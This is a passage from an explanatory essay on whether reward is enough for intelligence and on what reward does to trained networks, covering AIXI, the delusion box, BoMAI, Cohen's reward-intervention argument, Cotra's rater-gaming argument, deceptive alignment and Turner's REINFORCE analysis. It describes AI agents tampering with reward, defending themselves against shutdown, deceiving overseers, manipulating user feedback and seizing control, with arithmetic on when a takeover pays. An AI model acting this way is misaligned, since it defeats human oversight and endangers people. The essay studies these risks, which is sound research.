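Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have separate drives for food, water, social contact and avoiding pain, and that the importance of each changes with circumstances. This alone does not rule out a scalar reward, because one reward function can assign food a higher value when the animal is hungry. They also consider the reply that natural selection favours reproduction alone but produced animals with many internal rewards, so an agent trained on one reward might develop several of its own.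 They answer that the agent would have to modify its internal structure, and that designers would do better to build in several objectives from the start. This practical recommendation leaves open whether a single external reward could eventually be enough.

Vamplew and colleagues' safety objection applies even if the hypothesis is correct. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligent machine that uses all available resources to make paperclips. The intelligence that Silver and colleagues hope to get from a trivial reward would also make the agent's pursuit of that reward dangerous. Vamplew and colleagues want agents to show people the trade-offs between objectives so that people can review and revise them, but they admit that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers.

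#### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Singh and Precup, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, also co-wrote a paper later in 2021 on what reward can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through reward alone. They concentrate on Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and what the agent does in it, and prove that these rewards cannot express some tasks. One such task is to walk across a grid always in the same direction, where any direction will do.

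A smaller example shows why. An agent passes through two rooms, each with buttons A and B, and its task is to press a different button in each room. Pressing A then B should earn the highest possible total, $T$, and so should B then A. Together these two runs use each button once in each room, so the four possible rewards add up to $2T$. The other two runs, A in both rooms and B in both rooms, also use each button once in each room, so their totals add up to $2T$ as well. Neither can exceed $T$, so both equal $T$. Pressing the same button in both rooms therefore earns as much as doing the task correctly.

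One remedy is to make the agent's memory part of the situation. If the second room displays the button that the agent pressed in the first, the reward can depend on both presses. Abel and colleagues found efficient algorithms that construct a suitable Markov reward for a task or report that none exists. They also tested random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. Alice also needs to know which environment Bob will act in, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

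#### The conditions for reward to express a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the exact conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds. It represents a goal as preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
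|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy both matter but cannot be compared |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options does not change which is better | Earning as much as possible while average pollution stays under a limit |
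| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble on X and Z is exactly as good as Y | Safety always comes before speed, however small the risk |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Pressing a different button in each room |

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed for choices under uncertainty. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth. Together, the axioms ensure that the value $u$ of an event $t$ followed by a history $h$ has the form

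$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the event and $\gamma(t)$ is the discount that it applies to everything afterwards. In the example with two rooms, pressing A first makes B the better second choice, and pressing B first makes A better. A discount can shrink a preference or remove it, but can't reverse it, so no discount fits this task.

If a goal satisfies only the first four axioms, reward can still express it, but the reward may have to depend on the whole history. The reward for each event is then the amount by which the event raises the value of the history so far. AIXI can receive such rewards, because the programs that represent its possible environments can use everything that has happened. The example with two rooms is therefore not a problem for AIXI, but strict priorities still are, because AIXI ranks actions by expected total reward.

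*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) advises designers to learn what these axioms rule out before they write a reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the theorem has settled the reward hypothesis. But Bowling and colleagues say they are addressing Sutton's hypothesis, not the one in *Reward is enough*. The requirement claim needs only some goals that reward can express and that require intelligence to achieve. Relieving a squirrel's hunger could be one of them, even if justice and mercy are not. The formal results matter more to a developer who already has a capable learning agent and wants it to do something specific.

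### Human data and the "era of experience"

In the 2021 paper, Silver and colleagues also argued that predicting text might not be enough for the broader uses of language, and that a system trained on human examples might be limited to behaviour people had already shown. They wrote that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to teach an agent to build a nut harvester.

Slides on *Reward is Enough* from a 2025 McGill University course suggest a different title, "Interaction + Goals are enough", which emphasizes what an agent does in the world and doesn't mention a scalar signal. The slides present the paper as a thought experiment and say that most environments used in reinforcement learning research are not rich enough for the hypothesis. They list efficient reward maximization as an unsolved challenge.

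Silver and Sutton (2025) wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that reinforcement learning had mastered games and other simulated tasks with clear rewards, but had not extended to open-ended problems in the real world. Training on human data had produced much more general systems, but they think this approach is reaching its limits because systems trained this way cannot go beyond what people already know. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience.

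Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, by interacting with a program that checks proofs. This supports the view that reward can take a system well beyond its human examples, but it does not show that reward could have replaced them.

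Silver and Sutton also want rewards to measure the consequences of an agent's actions. They argue that in most language model training, a person judges an answer before anyone has seen its effects. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the system Silver and Sutton propose would instead compute a reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. A neural network would choose and combine these signals, and the user's reports of satisfaction would gradually correct it. They suggest that this could stop a system from maximizing something like paperclip production once people showed concern, but acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

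Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that developers already know, even in outline, how to make such agents follow instructions or care about people. The fitness example shows the difficulty, because a step counter also records steps when someone shakes it, and an agent might find it easier to persuade a user to report satisfaction than to improve the user's health. Feedback can correct such failures only if the user notices them and the agent hasn't influenced the feedback. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that developers write reward functions in code, not natural language, so he expects specification failures to return as a serious problem. A learned reward network that responds to the user's own words, as Silver and Sutton propose,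 is a partial answer, but its rewards may not match what the user wants.

Developers usually pretrain language models on text before reinforcement learning. This doesn't affect the requirement claim, which doesn't depend on how an agent acquired its abilities, but it makes the training claim harder to test. A defender could count pretraining as the innate knowledge that Silver and colleagues allowed designers to provide. But such a model already has language and a great deal of knowledge about the world before it receives its first reward, so its general intelligence is weak evidence that reward alone could have produced that language and knowledge. A clear test would need an agent that acquired both from reward in a rich world without first learning from human data. AlphaZero learned without human games, but only in the small worlds of board games, and AlphaProof started from human proofs.

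Pretraining also complicates the motivation claim. A model learns to predict text about people pursuing all kinds of aims, and it can imitate people with many of those aims before reinforcement learning begins. Reward then strengthens some of these tendencies and weakens others, and reward-seeking is only one of the tendencies it could strengthen.

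## Why AIXI would seize its reward signal, and how this became a forecast

AIXI seeks reward by design, because Hutter made the sum of rewards its objective. Researchers who studied AIXI concluded that it would take control of whatever produces its reward, by force if necessary. Some of them went on to predict the same of trained systems, though a trained model may or may not come to seek reward.

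### From the reward channel to a takeover

Any real agent receives its reward through a physical channel. Suppose an operator watches an agent work and types a score on a keyboard connected to the agent by a cable. The operator means the score to reflect the quality of the work, but the agent receives only the signal from the cable.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) argues that AIXI would seize control of its reward if it could. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, so if a computer could simulate the world, one of its hypotheses is that the reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Because this hypothesis is true, it will keep predicting the rewards correctly, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to dominate AIXI's beliefs eventually. AIXI then looks for the course of action with the highest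 expected total reward. If one exists that would let it take over the world and set its reward to the maximum, AIXI will find it and carry it out.

The argument depends on AIXI's objective as much as on its knowledge and planning. AIXI's equation counts only the reward received, not what the operator meant by it, so a reward that AIXI enters for itself counts as much as one it earns by doing the work. An agent that cared about the work could discover the same way to control its reward and have no use for it.

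The argument does not prove that every version of AIXI would seize its reward signal. As long as nobody interferes with the keyboard, the hypothesis that good work earns reward fits the data equally well, and the weight AIXI gives each hypothesis depends on the choice of reference machine. With one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, AIXI might press only the left button forever.

### The delusion box

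According to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau made a similar argument formally in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They gave agents modelled on AIXI a device called a delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent's inputs. One part of each action affects the environment as usual, and the other is a small program that the box runs on every observation before the agent receives it. At first the program passes everything through unchanged.

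The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions work this way, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to believe the box probably exists. They then compare four agents that learn and plan in the same way but have different objectives.

The reinforcement learning agent programs the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Let $P$ be the probability that it assigns to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the reward per step that it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, since Ring and Orseau generously allow the agent a full reward in worlds that contain no box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

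$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

For an agent that earns 0.7 per step from honest work, the threshold is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. If honest work earns nothing, the threshold is 1/2.

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal. It scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that score. It uses the box if faking the observations is faster than reaching the goal. If real success takes ten steps and the fake takes four, the box is worth trying when the probability that it works exceeds $2^{4-10}$, or 1/64. The prediction-seeking agent scores by guessing its next input correctly, so it makes the box produce an input that is easy to guess.

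Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can, so it has no use for a signal it wrote itself, because it learns nothing from it. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, although an agent that wants only knowledge would not necessarily do anything useful with it.

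The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, which shows that the problem can affect any objective defined on an agent's inputs, not only reward. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposed defining the objective on the agent's model of the world instead. Such an agent can predict that the box would change what it sees but not the world. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an agent without one will have simpler and more serious failures. In a 2013 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy still considered wireheading an unsolved problem for sufficiently capable self-improving machines, though he said many disagreed.

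#### Why the agent would defend itself

An agent that only sets its reward to 1 is useless but harmless. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user, except that it can still reason and receive information about the world. The danger appears in the second half of their paper, where the environment can also overwrite the agent's code.

In their simplified case, the agent could become only one other program, a "simpleton" that makes the box report zero. The original agent receives the maximum reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so its best behaviour is that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. Ring and Orseau note that an agent might make itself safe enough to use the box by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

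Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than proofs, and the part about survival applies to a modified AIXI. The original AIXI plans as though nothing could overwrite its policy, so it has no concept of its own death. To model survival, Ring and Orseau had to place the agent's code inside the environment and imagine an infinitely fast computer outside the environment running it.

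### When a takeover pays

The delusion box costs nothing to use, but a real takeover would take time and could fail. Suppose a task pays 0.7 per step for 100 steps, a total of 70. A takeover costs 10 unpaid steps. If it succeeds, it pays 1 per step for the remaining 90, and if it fails, people shut the agent down and it earns nothing more. With a chance of success $p$, the takeover is worth $90p$, so it beats the task when $p$ exceeds 70/90, or 0.78. Over 1,000 steps the threshold is 700/990, or 0.71. In general, a takeover pays when

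$$p > \frac{rT}{T - c}$$

where $r$ is the task's reward per step, $T$ is the number of steps and $c$ is the number of steps that the takeover costs. With a longer horizon the threshold falls towards $r$, but never below it. The result changes a great deal if a failed attempt only wastes ten steps and the agent then goes back to work.

| Number of steps | Chance of success needed if failure ends all reward | Chance needed if the agent returns to work after failing |
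|---|---|---|
| 30 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The threat of shutdown therefore restrains a reward maximizer, but only until a takeover is likely enough to succeed. A higher reward for honest work also restrains it. If that reward is 0.95 per step, even a takeover that is certain to succeed isn't worthwhile within 100 steps. While its chances are poor, a reward maximizer keeps doing its task, and its behaviour looks the same as that of an agent that cares about the task.

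Designers can also prevent a takeover by limiting the agent's horizon. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a variant of AIXI called BoMAI, which works in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door, and BoMAI counts only the rewards of the current episode. Anything it causes outside the room happens too late to affect those rewards, so it gains nothing from power over the outside world.

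Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The argument for its safety depends on a further assumption about which hypotheses it comes to believe. Like AIXI, BoMAI requires far more computation than any real computer can provide. It might also manipulate the operator into giving it unearned rewards. But BoMAI is still a full reward maximizer, so pursuing reward leads to a takeover only if the agent also plans far enough ahead and can affect enough of the world.

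### The assumptions of the general argument

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne of Oxford extended the argument from AIXI to any sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" describes a hypothetical magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

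Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, and from then on the agent will try to control what the camera sees.

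Cohen goes through the argument's six assumptions in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. The table's comparison with AIXI and trained networks follows from how each works.

| Assumption | AIXI | A trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do | Satisfies it, by considering every computable hypothesis | Need not satisfy it, since it may never observe its reward or represent it |
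| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Satisfies it by definition | Need not satisfy it |
| It doesn't consider the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one | Depends on the prior and the situation | Need not satisfy it, since training may leave a strong bias towards the task |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Depends on the environment and the horizon | Need not satisfy it, since after training there may be no reward to observe |
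| The agent's available actions make a takeover possible | Depends on the world | Depends on the world |
| An advanced agent can beat a weaker one if winning is possible | Follows if its beliefs are accurate | Depends on its abilities, whatever it aims at |

Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it must spend its first few attempts at each game working out what earns points. He accepts that a system can perform a narrow task without such reasoning, but believes much economically valuable work requires it. The example assumes the agent can see its score, whereas a language model in use usually has a written request to work from instead.

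Cohen says the assumption about rational planning doesn't have to hold, because he has designed an agent that violates it. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone makes a special effort to prevent this. Even a rational agent might refuse the experiment if it had an aim other than reward. A monk can predict that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still decline to try it, because the drug might change what the monk cares about.

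The plausibility of the two hypotheses depends on the task. For a chess program, the distal hypothesis is that winning earns reward. The proximal hypothesis has to describe a planet with a computer on it that simulates a chess game and registers the result. Cohen considers this so much more complicated that a rational agent would never bother to test it. An agent that works among computers and cameras already needs a detailed model of them, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

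One of the podcast's hosts asked whether designers could cover the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal for this, such as a button, and that the agent could then believe its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. The button makes the proximal hypothesis more complicated but doesn't refute it. Cohen thought that enough such measures might strongly bias the agent against the proximal hypothesis, and he wanted researchers to investigate this.

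The remaining assumptions explain why the agent would do more than use a piece of paper. It might be easier for the agent to overwrite the part of its memory that stores the reward, but people would notice and shut it down, so it would still have to stop them. Cohen doubts that other advanced reinforcement learners could guard the agent, since it could offer them maximum reward too. Even after a takeover, the agent would keep looking for ways to make its reward safer. In Cohen's example, it raises the chance of maximum reward for a million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$. At a reward of 1 per year, this increases its expected total reward by 0.9, and the agent has no better use for the energy.

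#### The premise missing from the list

The claim that the agent chooses its actions to obtain reward is not among the six assumptions. The argument takes it from the meaning of "reinforcement learning agent". *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, describes such agents as learning how their rewards depend on their actions and picking actions to maximize expected future rewards. It adds that today's agents can already play Go and drive cars. The description fits AIXI and the training procedure of many existing systems, but it does not necessarily fit the networks that the procedure produces.

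The podcast's hosts put this objection to Cohen and mentioned Alex Turner's essay, which argues that reward shapes a network's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. Cohen gave two replies. One was that an agent that has to discover its task must treat some observation, such as a game score or a user saying "perfect", as evidence about its goal. That observation functions as a reward, and the agent can tamper with it because it arrives through a physical channel.

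An agent can treat a signal as evidence about its goal without having the signal as its goal. A doctor reads a thermometer to learn whether a patient has a fever and gains nothing by cooling the thermometer. Cohen would describe the doctor as certain of the distal hypothesis. He says that a program that "just wants to win at chess" is the same as a reward maximizer convinced that reward comes only from winning. Cohen and Turner disagree partly about words, but Cohen thinks an agent would need an enormous bias to stay convinced, while Turner thinks ordinary training could easily produce an agent with no interest in reward.

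Cohen also replied that unless a system is trying to get reward, it is unlikely to get far more than any person could. This is a selection argument, an inference from what training favours to what the trained system aims at. AIXI's equation has no bearing on it, so it has to be judged by how training works.

### Forecasts about trained systems

Cohen and Hutter wrote in an article for the public, carried by The Decoder, that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity", because it would compete with people for all usable energy. They suggested a possible ban on agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation in environments that include people. This forecast has the closest connection to AIXI, since Hutter invented AIXI and the argument grew out of work on it.

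The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion from the definition of reinforcement learning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Cohen and colleagues cite for the step from reward to world takeover. Bostrom argued that if a reinforcement learning agent has a final goal at all, it is to maximize future reward, and that learning only improves the agent's estimates of how to get it. He inferred that such an agent would probably wirehead once it understood the world well enough to see the possibility. The inference is correct for AIXI, but applying it to a trained network means assuming that the network has the same objective as the algorithm that trained it.

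"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, warned that an agent able to act broadly enough could in principle tamper with its reward, because the reward has to be physically computed somewhere, for example by a sensor or a set of transistors. This is true whatever the agent wants, so it doesn't show that the agent would have a motive to tamper. Cohen and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that hijacking reward is "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave", but this doesn't settle whether training produces reward maximizers.

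Hutter also co-wrote *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) with Tom Everitt and others. They point out that people can easily see how tampering with a reward function would raise the reward, and find "no principled reason" why a future system "designed to maximize reward" could not do the same. "Designed to maximize reward" could describe the training algorithm, in which case it covers nearly all of reinforcement learning, or it could describe what the finished system computes when it chooses an action, which developers do not design directly.

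Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a widely read 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, argues that current methods can, on paper, align a system only with known functions of its sensory data and its reward. It predicts that a powerful enough intelligence optimizing any of these would kill everyone in a surprise attack and "have control of your reward button forever after". Turner took this as a prominent example of the assumption that reinforcement learning produces reward optimizers by definition.

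But the item only describes what would happen if a powerful intelligence did optimize such a function. Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky argues that training a system on an exact objective does not make it pursue that objective internally, and Turner acknowledges that several of the list's central items concern this gap. Yudkowsky's overall forecast therefore doesn't depend on reward, since a system with some other long-term aim could have the same reasons to remove people who might interfere.

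Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave the argument new prominence. In 2024 he, Cohen and others called in *Science* for strict regulation of advanced agents that plan over the long term. In 2025 he and his colleagues argued for building AI that is not an agent, partly on the ground that maximizing reward leads to dangerous instrumental goals (goals, such as gaining power, that are useful for almost any purpose). Turner objects that Bengio treats reinforcement learning as producing reward maximizers by definition. This objection doesn't address Bengio's other arguments, including that an imperfect objective becomes more harmful as the system pursuing it becomes more capable, and that models trained to imitate people can learn to deceive.

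#### An argument from selection

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, made a different case that relied on neither AIXI nor a definition. She imagined a company that trains a model on many tasks and rewards it according to human ratings, which are sometimes mistaken. An honest model loses reward whenever the truth displeases the raters, but a model that understands how they judge can give them what they will rate highly. Over many updates, training therefore favours the second kind of model. Cotra argued that once such a model was capable enough, it would have reason to take control from its raters.

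Suppose raters prefer a false answer to the true one on 5 of every 100 questions. An honest model earns at most 95 points, while a model that predicts the raters' choices can earn all 100. Cotra's argument holds only if this difference is large enough to affect training and the model acts on its understanding of the raters in new situations. Experiments could contradict either claim. Cotra also allowed that the model might end up with an aim other than reward, in which case it could seek high ratings only as a means to that aim.

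A commenter on Turner's essay made the same argument, that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to perform better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. The commenter concluded that gradient descent will tend to select for choosing actions that way.

### How common the mistake was

Three years before Turner's essay, "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, distinguished the objective used in training from any objective the trained system has. The paper considers the possibility that a network will itself learn to search for actions that serve some goal. It calls the training procedure the base optimizer and its measure of success the base objective. A network that has learned to search in this way is a mesa-optimizer, and its goal is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can differ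 from the base objective as long as pursuing it scores well enough in training.

Suppose developers reward a robot for clean floors, and it learns to want dust in its vacuum bag. Both aims lead it to vacuum a dusty house, but once the house is clean, the robot might empty the bag onto the floor to fill it again.

Hubinger and colleagues paid most attention to a case they called deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimizer that knew it was in training might score well on the base objective so that training would leave its own goal intact. It would seek reward only as a means to that end, and might stop once it no longer expected training to change it. Like AIXI, such a system could be dangerous, but its behaviour after training would depend on a goal that no one had written down.

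Two of the paper's co-authors replied to Turner. One wrote that the paper already contained the essay's basic point and that its account of deception made no sense without that point, but did not claim that the paper had communicated it well. The other wrote that the paper had been extremely explicit that nobody knew how to produce an agent that really optimizes a specified reward function. This co-author agreed that many alignment researchers used to make the mistake, but thought that most serious ones understood the distinction by 2022.

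Another commenter had described a similar change of mind in a section of "AGI safety from first principles", Richard Ngo's introduction to the subject. This commenter thought Turner had stated the point far too strongly and overestimated how many people were making the mistake. The commenter objected in particular to treating every argument that mentions reward optimization as suspect, because some could be restated without the error. Cotra's argument is an example, since it gives a reason why training might lead to reward-seeking. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had also written in 2019 that rewards in current systems guide training and are not "sources of value to agents".

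Turner replied that few people had fully absorbed the point, including some who called it obvious. As evidence, the essay quotes textbooks and papers that describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward. These quotations are weak evidence of a mistaken belief about trained networks, because "the agent" there can mean the learning algorithm, which engineers do build to increase reward. One commenter suggested that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked about the algorithm and the trained policy separately. Turner's stronger evidence was having still believed, after a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, that trained agents try to maximize reward.

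## What reward does to a network during training

Turner advised readers who assumed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers to check the mathematics. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models using descendants of REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992. In REINFORCE, the reward is a number that multiplies a change to the network's weights.

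### The REINFORCE update

When a network takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the grader returns reward $r$, the algorithm updates the weights $\theta$ by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to the action it took. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how fast the logarithm of that probability would rise if each weight increased, so moving the weights along the gradient makes the same action more likely in the same situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ keeps each step small, and the reward scales the step. A reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

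Suppose a robot sees a piece of trash and can either bin it or leave it on the floor. Its policy has one adjustable score for each option, and the robot starts by choosing each half the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 for binning the trash raises the probability of binning from 50 to 52.5 per cent. A reward of 10 would raise it to 73 per cent.

Engineers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward before they multiply. This often makes the estimated gradient less noisy (Cen and Chi, 2023, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*). If the robot succeeds 70 per cent of the time, a success counts as +0.3 and a failure as −0.7. Once it succeeds every time, the reward equals the baseline and the updates stop.

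For a language model, an action can be a whole response. The update then multiplies the gradient for every token by the same number, whether or not that token helped, and the effects on irrelevant tokens average out only over many responses. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes REINFORCE as the basis of PPO and GRPO, which developers commonly use for language models. PPO limits how far one batch of attempts can change the policy. GRPO takes its baseline from the average score of several responses to the same prompt. All three methods use the reward only after the network has acted.

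Even a reward that carries no information can change a network. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) studied training with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. A model's most frequent answers receive most of this reward. If the prompts are all mathematics problems that the model can usually solve, this can make correct answers more common. With a broad mix of prompts, random rewards make the model's output more random and damage its abilities. AIXI would eventually learn that its actions had no effect on such a reward, and would then have no reason to prefer one action to another.

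### A robot with a reward button

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner imagines a person who trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Suppose the robot could press the button itself, and that at first it does so by accident in one episode out of a million. Over 10,000 episodes, the chance of even one press is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

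In about 99 out of 100 such training runs, the robot never presses the button, so no update reinforces pressing it. In those runs, the final weights would be the same even if pressing the button gave a thousand times as much reward as binning trash.

The average update shows the same effect. For a policy with a separate score for each action, Cen and Chi give a formula in which the average change to an action's score is proportional to

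$$\pi(a \mid s)\, A(s, a)$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average. An action with a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.5 gets an average push of 0.25. A press with a probability of one in a million and an advantage of 1,000 gets 0.001. AIXI would treat the two very differently, because it compares predicted rewards and can choose an action it has never tried.

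This protection depends on how long training lasts. Over a million episodes, the chance of at least one press rises to 63 per cent. The effect of a press depends on the size of the reward. The arithmetic is the same as for the bin, with "press" and "don't press" as the two options. A reward of 1 raises the probability of pressing from 1 in a million to about 1.2 in a million. A reward of 100 raises it to 99.8 per cent in a single step, although PPO's limits are partly meant to prevent such jumps. Turner accepts that an early press would make further presses more likely, and recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing would do to it.

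Clay and colleagues found a similar barrier in language models. They rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that began with about a 3.5 per cent chance of producing it made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that began at about 0.5 per cent never learned it, and neither did models that began near zero. But a model can learn behaviour it almost never produced at first if the reward gives partial credit for getting closer. A robot could similarly learn to press its button if training happened to reward each step towards it, such as approaching the wall and then touching the panel.

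A neural network also differs from a table of separate scores because it uses the same weights in many situations. If training rewards the robot for pressing lift buttons, the robot may become more likely to press the reward button, even if it has never pressed that button before. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes that a language model normally gives every possible response some probability, and that training can raise a negligible probability until the response appears in practice. But *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that if the starting model is hardly better than random guessing at producing a response, the number of steps needed to make that response likely may grow exponentially with its length.

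### Equal rewards for different motives

So far we have described the robot in terms of probabilities, without referring to motives. Now suppose that three robots have learned to bin trash for different reasons, and that only the trainer could reach the button during training.

| What drives the robot | During training | When it can reach the button |
|---|---|---|
| It wants trash to be in the bin | Bins the trash, reward 1 | Goes on binning trash |
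| It wants reward | Bins the trash, reward 1 | Presses the button |
| It has a habit of moving crumpled objects to the bin | Bins the trash, reward 1 | Ignores the button |

All three robots earn the same total reward, so the trainer cannot use it to tell them apart. The reward also does not push training to turn one into another. Each update strengthens whatever produced the action in that network. If one motive becomes more common, something other than the reward must explain it, such as the network's starting weights or how easily it can learn each motive.

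Turner credits Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) with an earlier statement of this idea. Mikulik co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", and *Utility ≠ Reward* is an informal introduction to that paper. It distinguishes being optimized for something from optimizing for it. A bottle cap is highly optimized for sealing bottles but doesn't pursue any goal. Natural selection optimized people for reproduction, but they mostly pursue other things. If they mostly pursued reproduction, far more of them would donate sperm and eggs.

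Mikulik also imagines an agent that learns to reach maze exits whose doors are always red. Developers then freeze its policy and put it in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. It might find the doors anyway, or it might break down and walk into walls. It might also go skilfully to the red objects, which would suggest that it had learned to seek red things. The reward during training is the same in every case.

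*Utility ≠ Reward* goes further and argues that reward cannot be the policy's objective, because a policy cannot pursue something it cannot directly access. This is too strong, since people pursue posthumous fame, which they will never observe. Similarly, a network that had learned about a grader from other evidence could aim at a high score without ever receiving the score as an input.

### Turner's account of learning

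Turner's essay uses the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends to explain how reward shapes motives. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it. These might include the thought that seeing friends will be fun, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, and the habit of taking out a wallet after ordering. None of them is about reward. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought, and the person would have become a little more interested in reward itself.

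Turner concludes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent, and suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" because the usual word implies something pleasant. The trash-collecting agent is presumably processing information about trash when the button-press arrives, so the update strengthens recognizing trash, grabbing it and putting it away. If the agent later works out what the button does, it has no history of acting to get updates, and Turner sees no reason for it to start. Pope adds that the agent might still seek power by trying to control the button, but to stop people changing its values rather than to get reward.

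*Reward is not the optimization target* concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and that a reward function does not rank outcomes by how good they are. For example, designers often give a robot points for moving towards its goal, although the movement has no value in itself. The second conclusion is about the role of reward in training and could be true even if the first were false.

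Turner later narrowed the essay. Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 said this was not true in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A note from September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. In the comments, Byrnes favored softening the main claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward. The update rule supports Byrnes's wording, since it shows that training can produce an agent indifferent to reward but not that it usually will.

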